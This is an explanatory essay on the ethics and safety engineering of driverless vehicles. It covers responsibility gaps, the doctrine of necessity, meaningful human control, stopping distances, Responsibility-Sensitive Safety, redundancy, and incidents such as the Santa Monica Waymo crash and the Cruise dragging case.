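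Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin prefer to share responsibility among all users. Everyone who uses a driverless car knowingly exposes other people to a small risk, and that risk is much the same for each user. Using the car is not blameworthy, but users should share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, which might depend on mileage. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin seem right to reject holding only the user of the crashed car responsible, since that user may differ from the others only in having had bad luck.

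Their proposal suits private cars best, since robotaxi passengers don't own the vehicle and robotaxis often drive empty. The operator could still pay into the scheme and recover the money through fares, but this spreads the cost of a death without making anyone answerable for it. Eggert points out that people must be morally responsible for a harm to deserve punishment for it, but not to owe compensation. Insurance can therefore cover compensation without settling who, if anyone, deserves punishment.

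Later writers have tried to close more of this gap in responsibility. Eggert discusses whether people could accept responsibility in advance for whatever their machines do, somewhat like signing a waiver, and whether they could be blamed for deploying the machines recklessly or negligently. Some real failures do involve ordinary human error, as when a Waymo car passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information.

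The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests building military robots that can interpret human blame and respond to it. Carmakers can already do something similar by correcting a whole fleet's software after a crash. This may do more to prevent another death than punishing one driver would, but a bereaved family may reasonably want a person to be held responsible.

There will still be some deaths for which nobody is responsible. The argument then depends on its first claim, that using the machine is wrong unless someone would be responsible. By that standard, 100 road deaths a year, each with a guilty driver, could be preferable to 50 with nobody to blame. Eggert says that preferring more wrongful harm just so someone owes redress would be "fetishistic". Responsibility for a death matters because the victim's life mattered, so it would be strange to accept more deaths for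 the sake of responsibility.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the claim even for weapons. They argue that the crucial question is whether the technology distributes risk fairly. Sparrow himself takes a very different view of cars. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, he and Mark Howard argue that human driving should become illegal once driverless vehicles pose less risk to third parties.

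A responsibility gap is still worth avoiding where a company can avoid it. Eggert thinks a world in which people can put wrongs right is better, other things being equal. That gives companies a duty to keep records that explain a crash and to show them to investigators, because without an explanation of a death, nobody can be held responsible for it.

### Killing by plan

The contrast between a driver's reflexes and a programmer's advance decisions suggests another argument:

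1. We are lenient with a driver who kills someone in an emergency because the driver had no time to think.
2. A programmer who decides what the car will do has plenty of time.
3. Therefore, if the program steers the car into someone, the programmer has no such excuse, and the death looks like a planned killing.

*Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (Santoni de Sio, 2017) compares the programmer's position with English and American cases on necessity, a defence for people who do something normally illegal to avoid another harm. Some courts have treated necessity as an excuse, which means that the act was wrong but the person was not culpable. This fits people who panic, such as the passengers on the sinking ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* who threw a man into the sea because he was blocking a rope ladder to safety, but a programmer cannot claim to have panicked.

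But necessity can also be a justification, which means the act was lawful in the circumstances. In 2000 the English Court of Appeal considered the conjoined twins Gracie and Rosie Attard. Doctors expected both to die within six months if they stayed joined. Surgery would give Gracie a 94% chance of survival but would certainly kill Rosie. The court authorised it, and one judge explicitly relied on necessity. The doctors had planned the operation in detail, and the court had time to hear experts and check the facts. Planning made the justification more credible in this case, and it does not by itself make a killing harder to justify.

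The court's permission was narrow, however. Rosie's condition would have killed her sister, and Rosie herself would soon have died anyway. In 1884, by contrast, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens, of murder. Expecting to starve otherwise, they had killed and eaten a companion who was probably dying.

To find a crash that resembles the twins' case, Santoni de Sio has to imagine six vehicles about to fall from a high bridge. Aisha, a programmer, has designed her car to push one of them over the edge if that is the only way to save the other five. The vehicle it pushes contains a toddler, who would have died anyway. Aisha might say she did not intend to kill the child, since she couldn't know who would be there. She could appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits harm that a person foresees but does not intend. Santoni de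 Sio thinks this might answer a charge of intentional murder but not one of manslaughter.

In the usual dilemma, by contrast, a pedestrian on the pavement would be safe if the car did not swerve. Santoni de Sio concludes that programming cars to systematically hit otherwise uninvolved people seems unacceptable, even if it saves more lives. German criminal law leads to a similar result. Its necessity rule lets someone harm an uninvolved person only to protect a substantially weightier interest, and German lawyers generally deny that several lives outweigh one.

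The question is different when the harm is to property. An American court cleared a lorry driver who had damaged someone's property to avoid an oncoming vehicle, and Santoni de Sio thinks the law might even require driverless cars to do the same.

The argument therefore works against programs that redirect a crash onto uninvolved people, but these are a small part of what engineers write. Braking hard in a straight line doesn't single anyone out. The gap a car leaves beside a cyclist is a harder case. The engineers who choose it know that some people will get hurt over millions of overtakes, but they don't know who, and they don't want anyone to get hurt. An official who sets a speed limit is in much the same position. Neither is planning to kill anyone, but either may be negligent if the risk is unreasonable, and negligence is harder to excuse when they had months to think.

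It is also unclear how far rules about human killers apply to people who design machines. Most people think it is harder to justify doing harm than allowing it. Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* gives the example of Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he gets to hospital. It would be wrong for him to push a boulder out of his way if it would crush a trapped man, but he may drive on without stopping a boulder already rolling towards the man.

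When a driverless car swerves into someone, the machine is the immediate agent. Woollard argues that we can't assume that designing a machine to do harm has the same moral significance as doing the harm oneself. People may have to negotiate new conventions for such cases.

### How a vehicle differs from a weapon

Driverless vehicles may kill people by accident but are not designed to, as Santoni de Sio (2016) notes in *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*. Any death they cause is therefore a failure, whereas an autonomous weapon is meant to kill its target. Cars can still do as much damage as weapons, and an English judge once called them "potentially dangerous weapons" when explaining why drivers owe pedestrians so much care.

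The philosopher Patrick Lin imagined driverless cars halving America's road deaths from 32,000 a year to 16,000. They might do this by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 who would otherwise have lived. Trading some lives for others in this way is troubling.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that we should look at each person's risk when society makes the decision, before anyone knows who will die. Flying is sensible if it is safer than sailing, even if the plane then crashes. Likewise, if driverless cars reduce everyone's risk, introducing them is in everyone's interest, including that of the 4,000. Nobody could honestly tell a weapon's target that the weapon was in their interest. But the reply doesn't work if the cars make some group, such as cyclists, less safe, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that this would be a serious problem.

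In one way, the standard is stricter for vehicles than for weapons. Eggert notes that a weapon should attack only people who have made themselves liable to attack, for example by posing an unjust threat. People in ordinary traffic have not done this, so a car has no legitimate targets.

Worries about unpredictable behaviour, missing moral understanding and unclear responsibility apply to both autonomous weapons and driverless vehicles. Objections that depend on the ethics of war are harder to apply to vehicles. *Robots and Respect*, for instance, tries to explain people's unease about killer robots through the principles that govern how soldiers may fight.

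One defence of autonomous weapons applies fairly well to cars. *A case for "killer robots"* quotes the philosopher Susanne Burri, who argues that a robot does not need sophisticated moral reasoning if a conscientious commander uses it only where it can recognise when lethal force is permissible. A car's operational design domain can play a similar role by keeping the car out of situations it handles badly, so choosing the domain is a moral decision as well as a technical one.

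### Meaningful human control

Many critics of autonomous weapons want them to remain under "meaningful human control". If this meant that a human had to approve every dangerous action, no strongly autonomous car could comply. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions that do not require anyone to be at the controls:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
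- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one human involved in its design or operation.

A car without an operator can at least partly meet the tracking condition. For example, its designers want it to protect road workers, and it tracks that reason if it keeps clear of them even when the cones are arranged in an unfamiliar way. When Waymo's cars entered freeway work zones in 2026, they failed to respond to facts that mattered to everyone involved.

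Putting a person at the wheel doesn't guarantee that the car will track human reasons better. If that person has stopped paying attention, the car may respond to nobody's reasons. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worked out the tracking condition for vehicles that a human can also drive, such as Teslas with Autopilot. In a robotaxi, the reasons that matter in an emergency have to come from people who are not in the car, including its designers and operator.

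The tracing condition is harder to meet because it requires a person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for it. Having worked on the car is not enough, since hundreds of people did. In a large company, each engineer may understand one component, and perhaps nobody can explain why a neural network chose a particular path. The company could appoint an executive to approve each software release. That would help if the executive had enough evidence to judge the release and enough power to refuse it, but otherwise the company would only have chosen in advance who would take the blame.

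In 2016 Santoni de Sio thought full automation might be compatible with meaningful human control in principle, but hard to combine with it under the technology and law of the time. He expected a human driver or supervisor to be involved in some way for the next 10 to 15 years. Waymo began offering rides without a driver in 2020, and its remote agents cannot act as supervisors in an emergency.

### Do people make the decision after all?

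The most convincing defence of driverless cars is that people, not the machine, make the morally important decisions. People decide how the car should treat different risks, where it may drive and when it is safe enough to release. A public authority then decides whether to allow it. These people can act out of concern for others and can answer for their choices. They also have time to think, as did the court that considered the twins.

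Santoni de Sio argues that a public authority, preferably an elected one, should decide any programming that deliberately targets people or other vehicles. Companies might abuse that power, and citizens who disagree about the right answer may still accept one they helped choose.

This defence works well for an explicit rule, such as never mounting a pavement to avoid a crash. An engineer wrote the rule, a regulator can read it, and a court can ask why it was there. The defence works less well for a car that learned to drive from data. The company may approve the software because of its good overall record, without anyone having considered the manoeuvre that later kills someone. Eggert warns that tracing harms back to humans can lead us to underestimate how independently these systems act. The people who approved the car are responsible for taking that risk, but they did not necessarily decide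 on the fatal manoeuvre.

It is also unclear whose interests the approved car should serve. Eggert observes that individuals may, within limits, put their own lives before those of strangers, while a state must value all its citizens' lives equally. A driver might therefore be entitled to protect herself in ways that a state could not let her car protect her. Regulators can avoid this question by approving vehicles on their safety record alone, and even Germany's law on driverless vehicles sets no weights for dividing risk between a passenger and a cyclist. A few engineers then make that decision for everyone on the road, without authorisation from any public body.

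## Can a driverless vehicle always stop in time?

No vehicle travelling at a useful speed can always stop before a collision, whether a person or a computer is driving, because whether one happens also depends on how other people move. The claim that a driverless vehicle can always stop safely can also mean that it will reach a safe place after something on board breaks, or that it will still be able to stop if its computer or brakes fail. Engineers have more control over these faults because they choose the parts, but they can only make dangerous failures rare.

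### How far a car travels before it stops

A car covers some distance before its brakes take hold and some more while it slows down. At speed *v*, with a reaction time *t*, it travels *vt* before braking. If it then loses speed at a steady rate *a*, it takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*a*). The total stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

The table assumes a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, to allow for sensing, computing and the build-up of brake pressure. It also assumes that the vehicle decelerates at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road and 4 on a wet one.

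| Speed and road | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph, dry | 7 m | 13 m | 20 m |
| 65 mph, dry | 15 m | 60 m | 75 m |
| 65 mph, wet | 15 m | 106 m | 120 m |

Doubling a vehicle's speed doubles the distance it travels before braking but quadruples the distance it travels while braking, so quick reactions make the biggest relative difference at town speeds. At 30 mph, a person who took 1.5 seconds to react would need about 33 metres to stop, two thirds more than the computer. On the wet freeway, the same extra second of reaction time adds only a quarter. Heavy vehicles take longer to stop whether a person or a computer is driving. A loaded articulated lorry takes about eight seconds to stop from 100 km/h and covers about 110 metres, while a car can stop in about three seconds.

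A driving system can use the formula in reverse to choose a speed at which the vehicle can stop within the stretch of road it detects as clear. The vehicle can then stop before hitting a stationary object, such as a fallen tree, if its sensors reliably detect the object from far enough away. That speed doesn't ensure that it can stop for someone who steps into that clear stretch.

### Why no controller can rule out every collision

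*Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines these as states from which a collision will eventually occur whatever the vehicle does next. A vehicle may already be in such a state seconds before the crash.

*The region of inevitable collision*, a passage on motion planning, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall, that cannot avoid a crash by braking or steering. If the wall is too wide to steer around and the brakes slow the vehicle at 7 metres per second squared, the crash becomes unavoidable about 55 metres from the wall, even with an instant reaction. At 5 km/h, that distance is only 14 centimetres.

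Avoiding these states is straightforward if the controller can accurately predict where everything else will be. Fraichard reports that, given an accurate model of the future, his group could design motion strategies that never led to a collision. On a real road the controller has no such model, so designers commonly use one of two substitutes.

One way to ensure that a driverless car can always stop in time is to assume that every road user might go anywhere they physically could. A car at 30 mph needs about 2.4 seconds to stop, and a person running at 3 metres a second covers 7 metres in that time. The car would therefore have to treat anyone within 7 metres of its path as a possible obstacle, which on most city streets means everyone on the nearer pavement. As the car plans further ahead in time, the area that others could reach grows until it covers the whole road and no safe path remains.

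The other substitute is to assign probabilities to where people will go, as driverless cars do. This lets the car move, but it can only reduce the risk of a collision. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* uses this approach for robots in crowds, because a robot that strictly avoided every state that might make a collision inevitable had to stop and wait too often.

Stopping doesn't fully protect a car, because another vehicle can still hit it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) describe a car on a busy highway with others in front, behind and on both sides. Whatever the car does, it can't ensure that the others won't hit it. They observe that the only way to keep a car out of such positions is to leave it in the car park.

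Fraichard argues "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing" and proposes passive motion safety, which guarantees that if a collision happens, the vehicle will already have stopped. A vehicle can meet this guarantee with a limited field of view and without knowing what others will do. If everything that moved followed the same rule, there would be no collisions. The rule works well for a slow delivery robot, but it is much harder to follow on a street where people walk within a metre of traffic, and a car that stops in a lane of moving traffic may cause a different crash.

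### What Responsibility-Sensitive Safety promises

A carmaker might be able to promise that its car will never cause a collision, even if it cannot promise that the car will never be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a set of rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The rules express the legal duty of care in mathematical terms. A careful driver prepares for what others might reasonably do, not for everything they could conceivably do.

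The simplest rule concerns the gap to the car in front. The minimum safe gap, measured from bumper to bumper, is

*d* = *v*r ρ + ½*A*ρ² + (*v*r + *A*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *v*f² / (2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*r and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. *A* is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time, *b* is the least braking it will apply afterwards, and *B* is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. The first three terms add up to the furthest the rear car could travel before stopping. The last is the shortest distance in which the front car is expected to stop.

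Suppose both cars are travelling at 29 metres per second, or about 65 mph. Let ρ be 0.5 seconds, *A* 2 metres per second squared, *b* 6 and *B* 8. Then

*d* = 14.5 + 0.25 + 75 − 52.6 ≈ 37 metres

This is half the stopping distance in the table, because the car in front also needs room to stop.

RSS also specifies how the rear car must respond when the gap becomes too short, for instance because the front car has slowed. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate by more than *A*. After that it must brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is by induction. The car starts with a safe gap, and the formula leaves enough room for any period with a short gap to end without a collision, with the gap safe again or the car stopped. The same argument then applies to the next such period. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the rule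 for movement along a lane with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion, and proved that collisions cannot occur within the model.

RSS also includes rules for lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views. Together, the rules are meant to guarantee that nobody collides if every road user follows them, and that a driverless car that follows them won't be responsible for any collision it is in, even if other road users don't follow them.

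Both promises hold only if the assumptions are correct. If the car in front can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the safe gap in the example is 48 metres, and a car following 37 metres behind might hit it. If the car in front hits an obstacle and stops instantly, the necessary gap is about 90 metres. Drivers don't leave that much room on a busy freeway, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that planning for this case would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to choose the values, which seems right because a lower *B* allows more cars on the road but also more crashes, and a carmaker shouldn't make that trade-off alone.

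The proof also assumes that the car has detected the objects around it. Fraichard mentions a driver who died in May 2016 because his car's camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. A correct formula for the gap would not have helped, because the software had not detected the truck. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with perception separately, by requiring at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object.

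A third limitation is that RSS is designed to prevent only crashes for which the car would be responsible. A driver who always allowed for a child behind a parked car would have to drive very slowly down every residential street, so RSS lets the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not dash out in front of it. If one does, the car has to brake as soon as it detects her, but it may hit her without having broken any rule. The paper would let these assumptions vary with the place, so a regulator could require a stricter one outside a school.

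### The crash in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reported that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

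The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), is the fullest federal account. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and turned left into 24th Street. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane, went round the front of it, and ran across the road from behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The report confirms the 17 mph figure but gives no impact speed, so the 6 mph figure comes only from Waymo.

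The company's comparison with a human driver is plausible. If both brake at 7 metres per second squared, an impact at 14 mph instead of 6 mph means the human began braking about 0.3 seconds later than the computer. That is a modest advantage for a computer, and the slower impact benefited the girl.

However, the comparison uses the same starting speed for the human, and a small change in that speed makes a large difference. Under steady braking, a car's braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6², or 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes a distance proportional to 15², or 225. So if the car had been doing 15 mph when the girl appeared at the same distance ahead, with the same reaction time and brakes, it would have stopped before reaching her. On the same assumptions,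 the slower-reacting human would have stopped in time from about 12 mph. Real braking is not perfectly steady, and she might have run into the stationary car, but on Waymo's figures, driving 2 mph slower would probably have prevented the collision.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, objected to the comparison for a related reason. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that the model only measures how well a driver reacts once the child is visible, not whether a careful driver, seeing a school at drop-off time, would already have slowed down. He makes the same point about a Zoox robotaxi that hit an opening car door six days earlier, since a careful driver might have expected the door to open and moved over. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) quotes his observation that young drivers have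 quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), a study of how Waymo's software would have handled reconstructed fatal crashes, separates avoiding a conflict from responding to one that has already begun. It tests only the response, comparing the software with a model of a sober driver whose eyes are on the danger. This is a sensible way to measure emergency braking, but a company can't use it to show that a careful person would have done worse overall.

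The car hit her at 17 mph, well within the 25 mph limit at that point. But a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, and Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car had probably been speeding moments before. The published facts don't establish this, because a car could leave the zone at 15 mph and reach 17 within a few metres under ordinary acceleration. The car may have obeyed both limits and been speeding up past a queue of parents' cars because a sign allowed it to, when a thoughtful driver would probably have waited a little longer.

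The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into whether a Waymo car that struck a child near a school had "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March.

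In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a new reference model that can represent a driver who anticipates danger as well as one who reacts to it. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it; four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo and the others at Delft University of Technology. The simulated driver keeps updating its predictions of what others will do and can slow down before any conflict begins. This answers Koopman's objection in principle. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders could apply the model to the Santa Monica case if they had the car's recordings. Someone would still have to decide how cautious the simulated driver should be outside a school.

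### Reaching a safe place after a fault

This section has so far assumed that the car is working properly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish nominal safety, which means making safe decisions when everything works, from functional safety, which concerns broken hardware and faulty software. A car needs both, since reliable hardware and software can still carry out an unsafe decision.

When a driverless car cannot or should not continue its trip, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. The cause might be a flat tyre, a dirty sensor, a failed computer or a snowstorm outside the car's operational design domain. What counts as minimal risk depends on what the car can still do. A car with a worn sensor may be able to drive to a depot, while one with a damaged steering motor may have to stop where it is.

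A car with a fault has to keep driving longer to reach a safer stopping place. From 65 mph, a gentle stop at 4 metres per second squared takes about seven seconds and 106 metres, and leaves the car in its lane. Crossing to the hard shoulder might take half a minute, and reaching the next exit might take several minutes. These safer options require more of the car to keep working, including enough sensors to change lanes safely. Designers therefore have to decide how long the car must keep working after something breaks, and a truck on a rural freeway may need more time than a taxi in town.

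When an ordinary car fails in a dangerous situation, the driver deals with it. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) states that responsibility also passes to the human when a self-driving car has a mechanical or software failure in such a situation. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, and a remote agent would connect too late.

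The driver of an ordinary car is also a mechanical backup. If the power steering fails, the driver can turn the wheel with more effort, and if the brake booster fails, the driver can press the pedal harder. A Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, and a robotaxi that does have them has nobody in the driver's seat to use them.

A strongly autonomous vehicle must be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault for at least long enough to reach a minimal risk condition. Many machines only need to be fail-safe. A lift, for example, can clamp its brakes and stay put when the power goes off. A car at 65 mph can't safely shut down in the same way, because it would keep moving without steering or computing.

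### When the brakes or the computer fail

Engineers make a vehicle fail-operational mainly through redundancy, which means providing more than one way to do each essential job:

- **Braking:** two separate systems, either of which can stop the car.
- **Steering:** two motors, or one with two sets of windings, each with its own controller.
- **Power:** two supplies, so that a short circuit in one doesn't disable both brakes and steering.
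- **Computing:** a second computer that monitors the first and can at least bring the car to a stop.

Waymo has said its cars carry backups of all four kinds. The backup computer can be much simpler than the main one, because it only has to end the trip. But it needs some view of the road, or it may stop the car in front of a lorry.

A backup often does less than the system it replaces. Suppose a fault leaves a car with half its normal braking, 3.5 metres per second squared instead of 7. Its stopping distance at 65 mph rises from 75 metres to about 135. In the RSS example, lowering *b* from 6 to 3.5 raises the safe following gap from 37 metres to 91. The car can still brake, but it is unsafe at its old speed and following distance, so it has to detect the loss immediately and fall back. It also has to test its backups regularly, because a spare brake can fail without anyone noticing until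 it is needed.

Redundancy works best when the parts fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two braking systems has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in that hour is 1 in 100 million. Now suppose that 1% of failures have a cause that disables both systems, such as water in a shared connector. The chance of losing both rises to about 1 in a million, which is a hundred times higher. Making each brake more reliable would help only a little, so engineers would do better to find the shared connector.

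A common-cause failure can disable a system and its backup together. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket had two guidance units running the same software. Both hit the same programming error and shut down within a fraction of a second, and the rocket broke up. Two identical computers in a car protect it against a failed chip but not against a mistake in the code they share. Using different kinds of sensor reduces the risk of a shared failure, though thick fog weakens both cameras and lidar. Every braking system in the car also acts through the same four tyres, so ice can make them all ineffective at once.

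Several standards cover parts of this problem. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, deals with faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. It grades hazards by how severe they are, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control the result, and requires more rigorous engineering for the worst ones. Removing the driver makes many hazards harder to control, which raises their grades. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a camera works as designed but misses a pedestrian at dusk. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing Level 3 and Level 4 systems as a whole. These standards require developers to look for ways a car might fail to stop and make them acceptably unlikely, but they cannot guarantee that it will always stop.

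The United Nations also sets vehicle rules, which many countries apply but the United States does not. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane-keeping in cars that have a driver. As a last resort, if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must slow down by itself with its hazard lights on, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. UN negotiators have since drafted a wider regulation that includes vehicles with no driver. It would require the manufacturer to provide a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. For a driverless car, the safety case has to cover the stop itself, including whether the car comes to rest somewhere safe for everyone else.

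## Who can stop a driverless vehicle, and when does stopping do harm?

A driverless vehicle usually stops without being told to, but people sometimes need to stop it or get it moving again. A passenger who feels ill, a police officer closing a street, or a regulator who has lost confidence in a whole fleet, for example, all have some means of doing so. Companies have struggled most with cars that stopped in the way of ambulances and cars that drove into places they should have recognised as closed.

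| Who | Means | Likely delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle | Its software brakes or pulls over | A fraction of a second, or longer to find a safe place | It may misjudge what has happened |
| A passenger | A request to pull over | Until the car finds a space | Too slow in an emergency |
| Police or fire crews | Hand signals, a call to the company, or taking the wheel | Minutes | It takes them away from the emergency |
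| The remote centre | Advice over a mobile network | Seconds, or minutes if there is a queue | Lost connections and too many requests |
| The operator | New instructions or software for the fleet | Hours, or weeks for a software fix | It has to notice and understand the problem first |
| The regulator | An order that restricts or ends the service | Days or weeks | It depends partly on what the company discloses |

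### The car that dragged a pedestrian

The vehicle can act faster than any person, but it may act on wrong information about the scene. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It should have stayed there, but it pulled over towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet, which added to her severe injuries.

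Engineers hired by Cruise to investigate found that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. It therefore moved the car to clear the lane, which is reasonable after a minor side impact. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision.

California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because the company had not been open about the second movement. The California Assembly Transportation Committee records that Cruise lost both its permit to deploy cars and its permit to test them without a human operator. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

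After a collision, a driverless car should probably remain still unless it has good evidence that nobody is underneath or beside it. Staying put may block a lane, sometimes after only a harmless scrape, but this is much less serious than the risk of crushing someone by moving.

In *When Stopping Fails*, Yash Tandon and colleagues classify eleven publicly reported incidents by the part of the driving system that seems to have failed. Perception fails when the car misreads the scene, planning when it picks a bad manoeuvre or stopping place, and control when it carries out its movements badly or cannot move at all. For example, several cars pulled over during a storm in Austin in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp, which they classify as a planning failure. They attribute the dragging to perception and control, though the car's choice to pull over also looks like a planning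 error.

The classification helps engineers see that better sensors would not prevent every bad stop. It can't show which failures are most common. Seven of the eleven incidents have two labels, five come from coverage of a single hearing, and one involves a delivery robot. Tandon and colleagues worked from public accounts, which rarely reveal what the software had detected. The Cruise car did the extra harm by moving again after it had stopped, although their text suggests that the sudden stop caused it.

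### What a passenger can do

A Waymo passenger can call a support worker or press an on-screen button to ask the car to pull over. After a request to pull over, the car looks for a suitable place to stop, much as it would at the end of a trip. That is adequate for someone who feels sick on a city street, but on a freeway the nearest suitable place may be several minutes away.

A button that stopped the car immediately would be more powerful but more dangerous, because a drunk or frightened passenger could halt the car in a fast lane. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares such controls with the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press. Having that button doesn't guarantee a quick stop. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. People passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped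 the escalator, and he later died.

Passengers may also notice a problem too late to avoid danger by asking the car to pull over. In May 2026, a Bay Area rider posted a video of a Waymo behaving strangely in a freeway construction zone and wrote, "Just saw death flash before my eyes" (SFist, 2026). Pulling over does little good if the car is already among the cones, and if the car is empty, nobody inside can ask it to stop.

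California requires operators to have a passenger safety plan. The state approved Waymo's updated plan in August, when the company was expanding its territory and adding a new vehicle called Ojai (California Public Utilities Commission, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Such a plan protects passengers, but many of the people who most need the car to stop or move are outside it.

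### What police and fire crews can do

A police officer can move an ordinary driver along by shouting. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) describes what firefighters may have to do with a driverless car:

1. Approach the car and try to direct it with hand signals.
2. If that fails, speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone.
3. Ask the company's worker to reposition the car remotely.
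4. If the worker can't, wait for the company to release the controls, then drive the car away.

Some of this delay is justified, because without checks a thief could put on a yellow jacket and take over a robotaxi. But each check takes a firefighter's time during an emergency. The last step also requires a steering wheel, which Tesla's Cybercab and Zoox's robotaxi lack.

The best-known case happened in Austin on 1 March 2026, when a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others near a bar on West Sixth Street. The first emergency call came at 1:58 am. An ambulance commander told a city hearing, covered by The Austin Chronicle, that about eight minutes after the call a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. The car was on its way to pick up a passenger nearby, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin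 mass shooting* (2026).

Accounts differ slightly on how the car was moved. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting* describes a police officer getting in to help move it, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1543* (2026) describes an officer contacting Waymo through the car's speaker before it went into a parking garage. Both may have happened. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the officer moved the car within two minutes of arriving and that local officials did not think the car had significantly hindered the response.

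The car therefore seems to have done little harm that night, but only because the ambulance had another route and an officer was free to deal with the car. If the street had been a dead end, or every officer had been busy, the same stop could have led to a death.

By July the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), thought such cases had become a pattern. In a letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) wrote that driverless vehicles had blocked ambulances and firefighters, driven into active emergency scenes, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. It called this behavior a "functional insufficiency" and said emergency scenes were not rare edge cases.

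The letter contains no rates, so it doesn't show that robotaxis obstruct emergency crews more often than human drivers do. Human drivers also freeze, park badly and ignore sirens. However, a confused human driver can usually understand an instruction to reverse, and the crew doesn't have to phone a company to get the vehicle moved.

### When hundreds of cars need help at once

A remote worker can often resolve a stoppage by telling the car that a path is clear. The transmission delay is short for a car that has already stopped. The companies that answered the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported average one-way delays of between about 100 and 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. Waiting for a worker to become available can add several minutes.

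Such a queue formed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm this choice. Waymo had introduced the check as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the spike in requests created a backlog and added to congestion.

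Waymo gave the state more detail. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were operating in the affected area. They stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes each, or at least 53 hours in total. In its filing, Waymo emphasised that over 96% of the stoppages ended when the car continued on its way. The city calculated that as many as 64 might have required someone to retrieve the car.

An example shows how a queue can grow this long. The figures are invented, except for the 829 cars and the 70 agents Waymo had on duty worldwide in February 2026. Suppose all 70 agents serve San Francisco and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 140 requests a minute. If each car sends one request an hour, about 14 requests arrive every minute, and seven agents can handle them.

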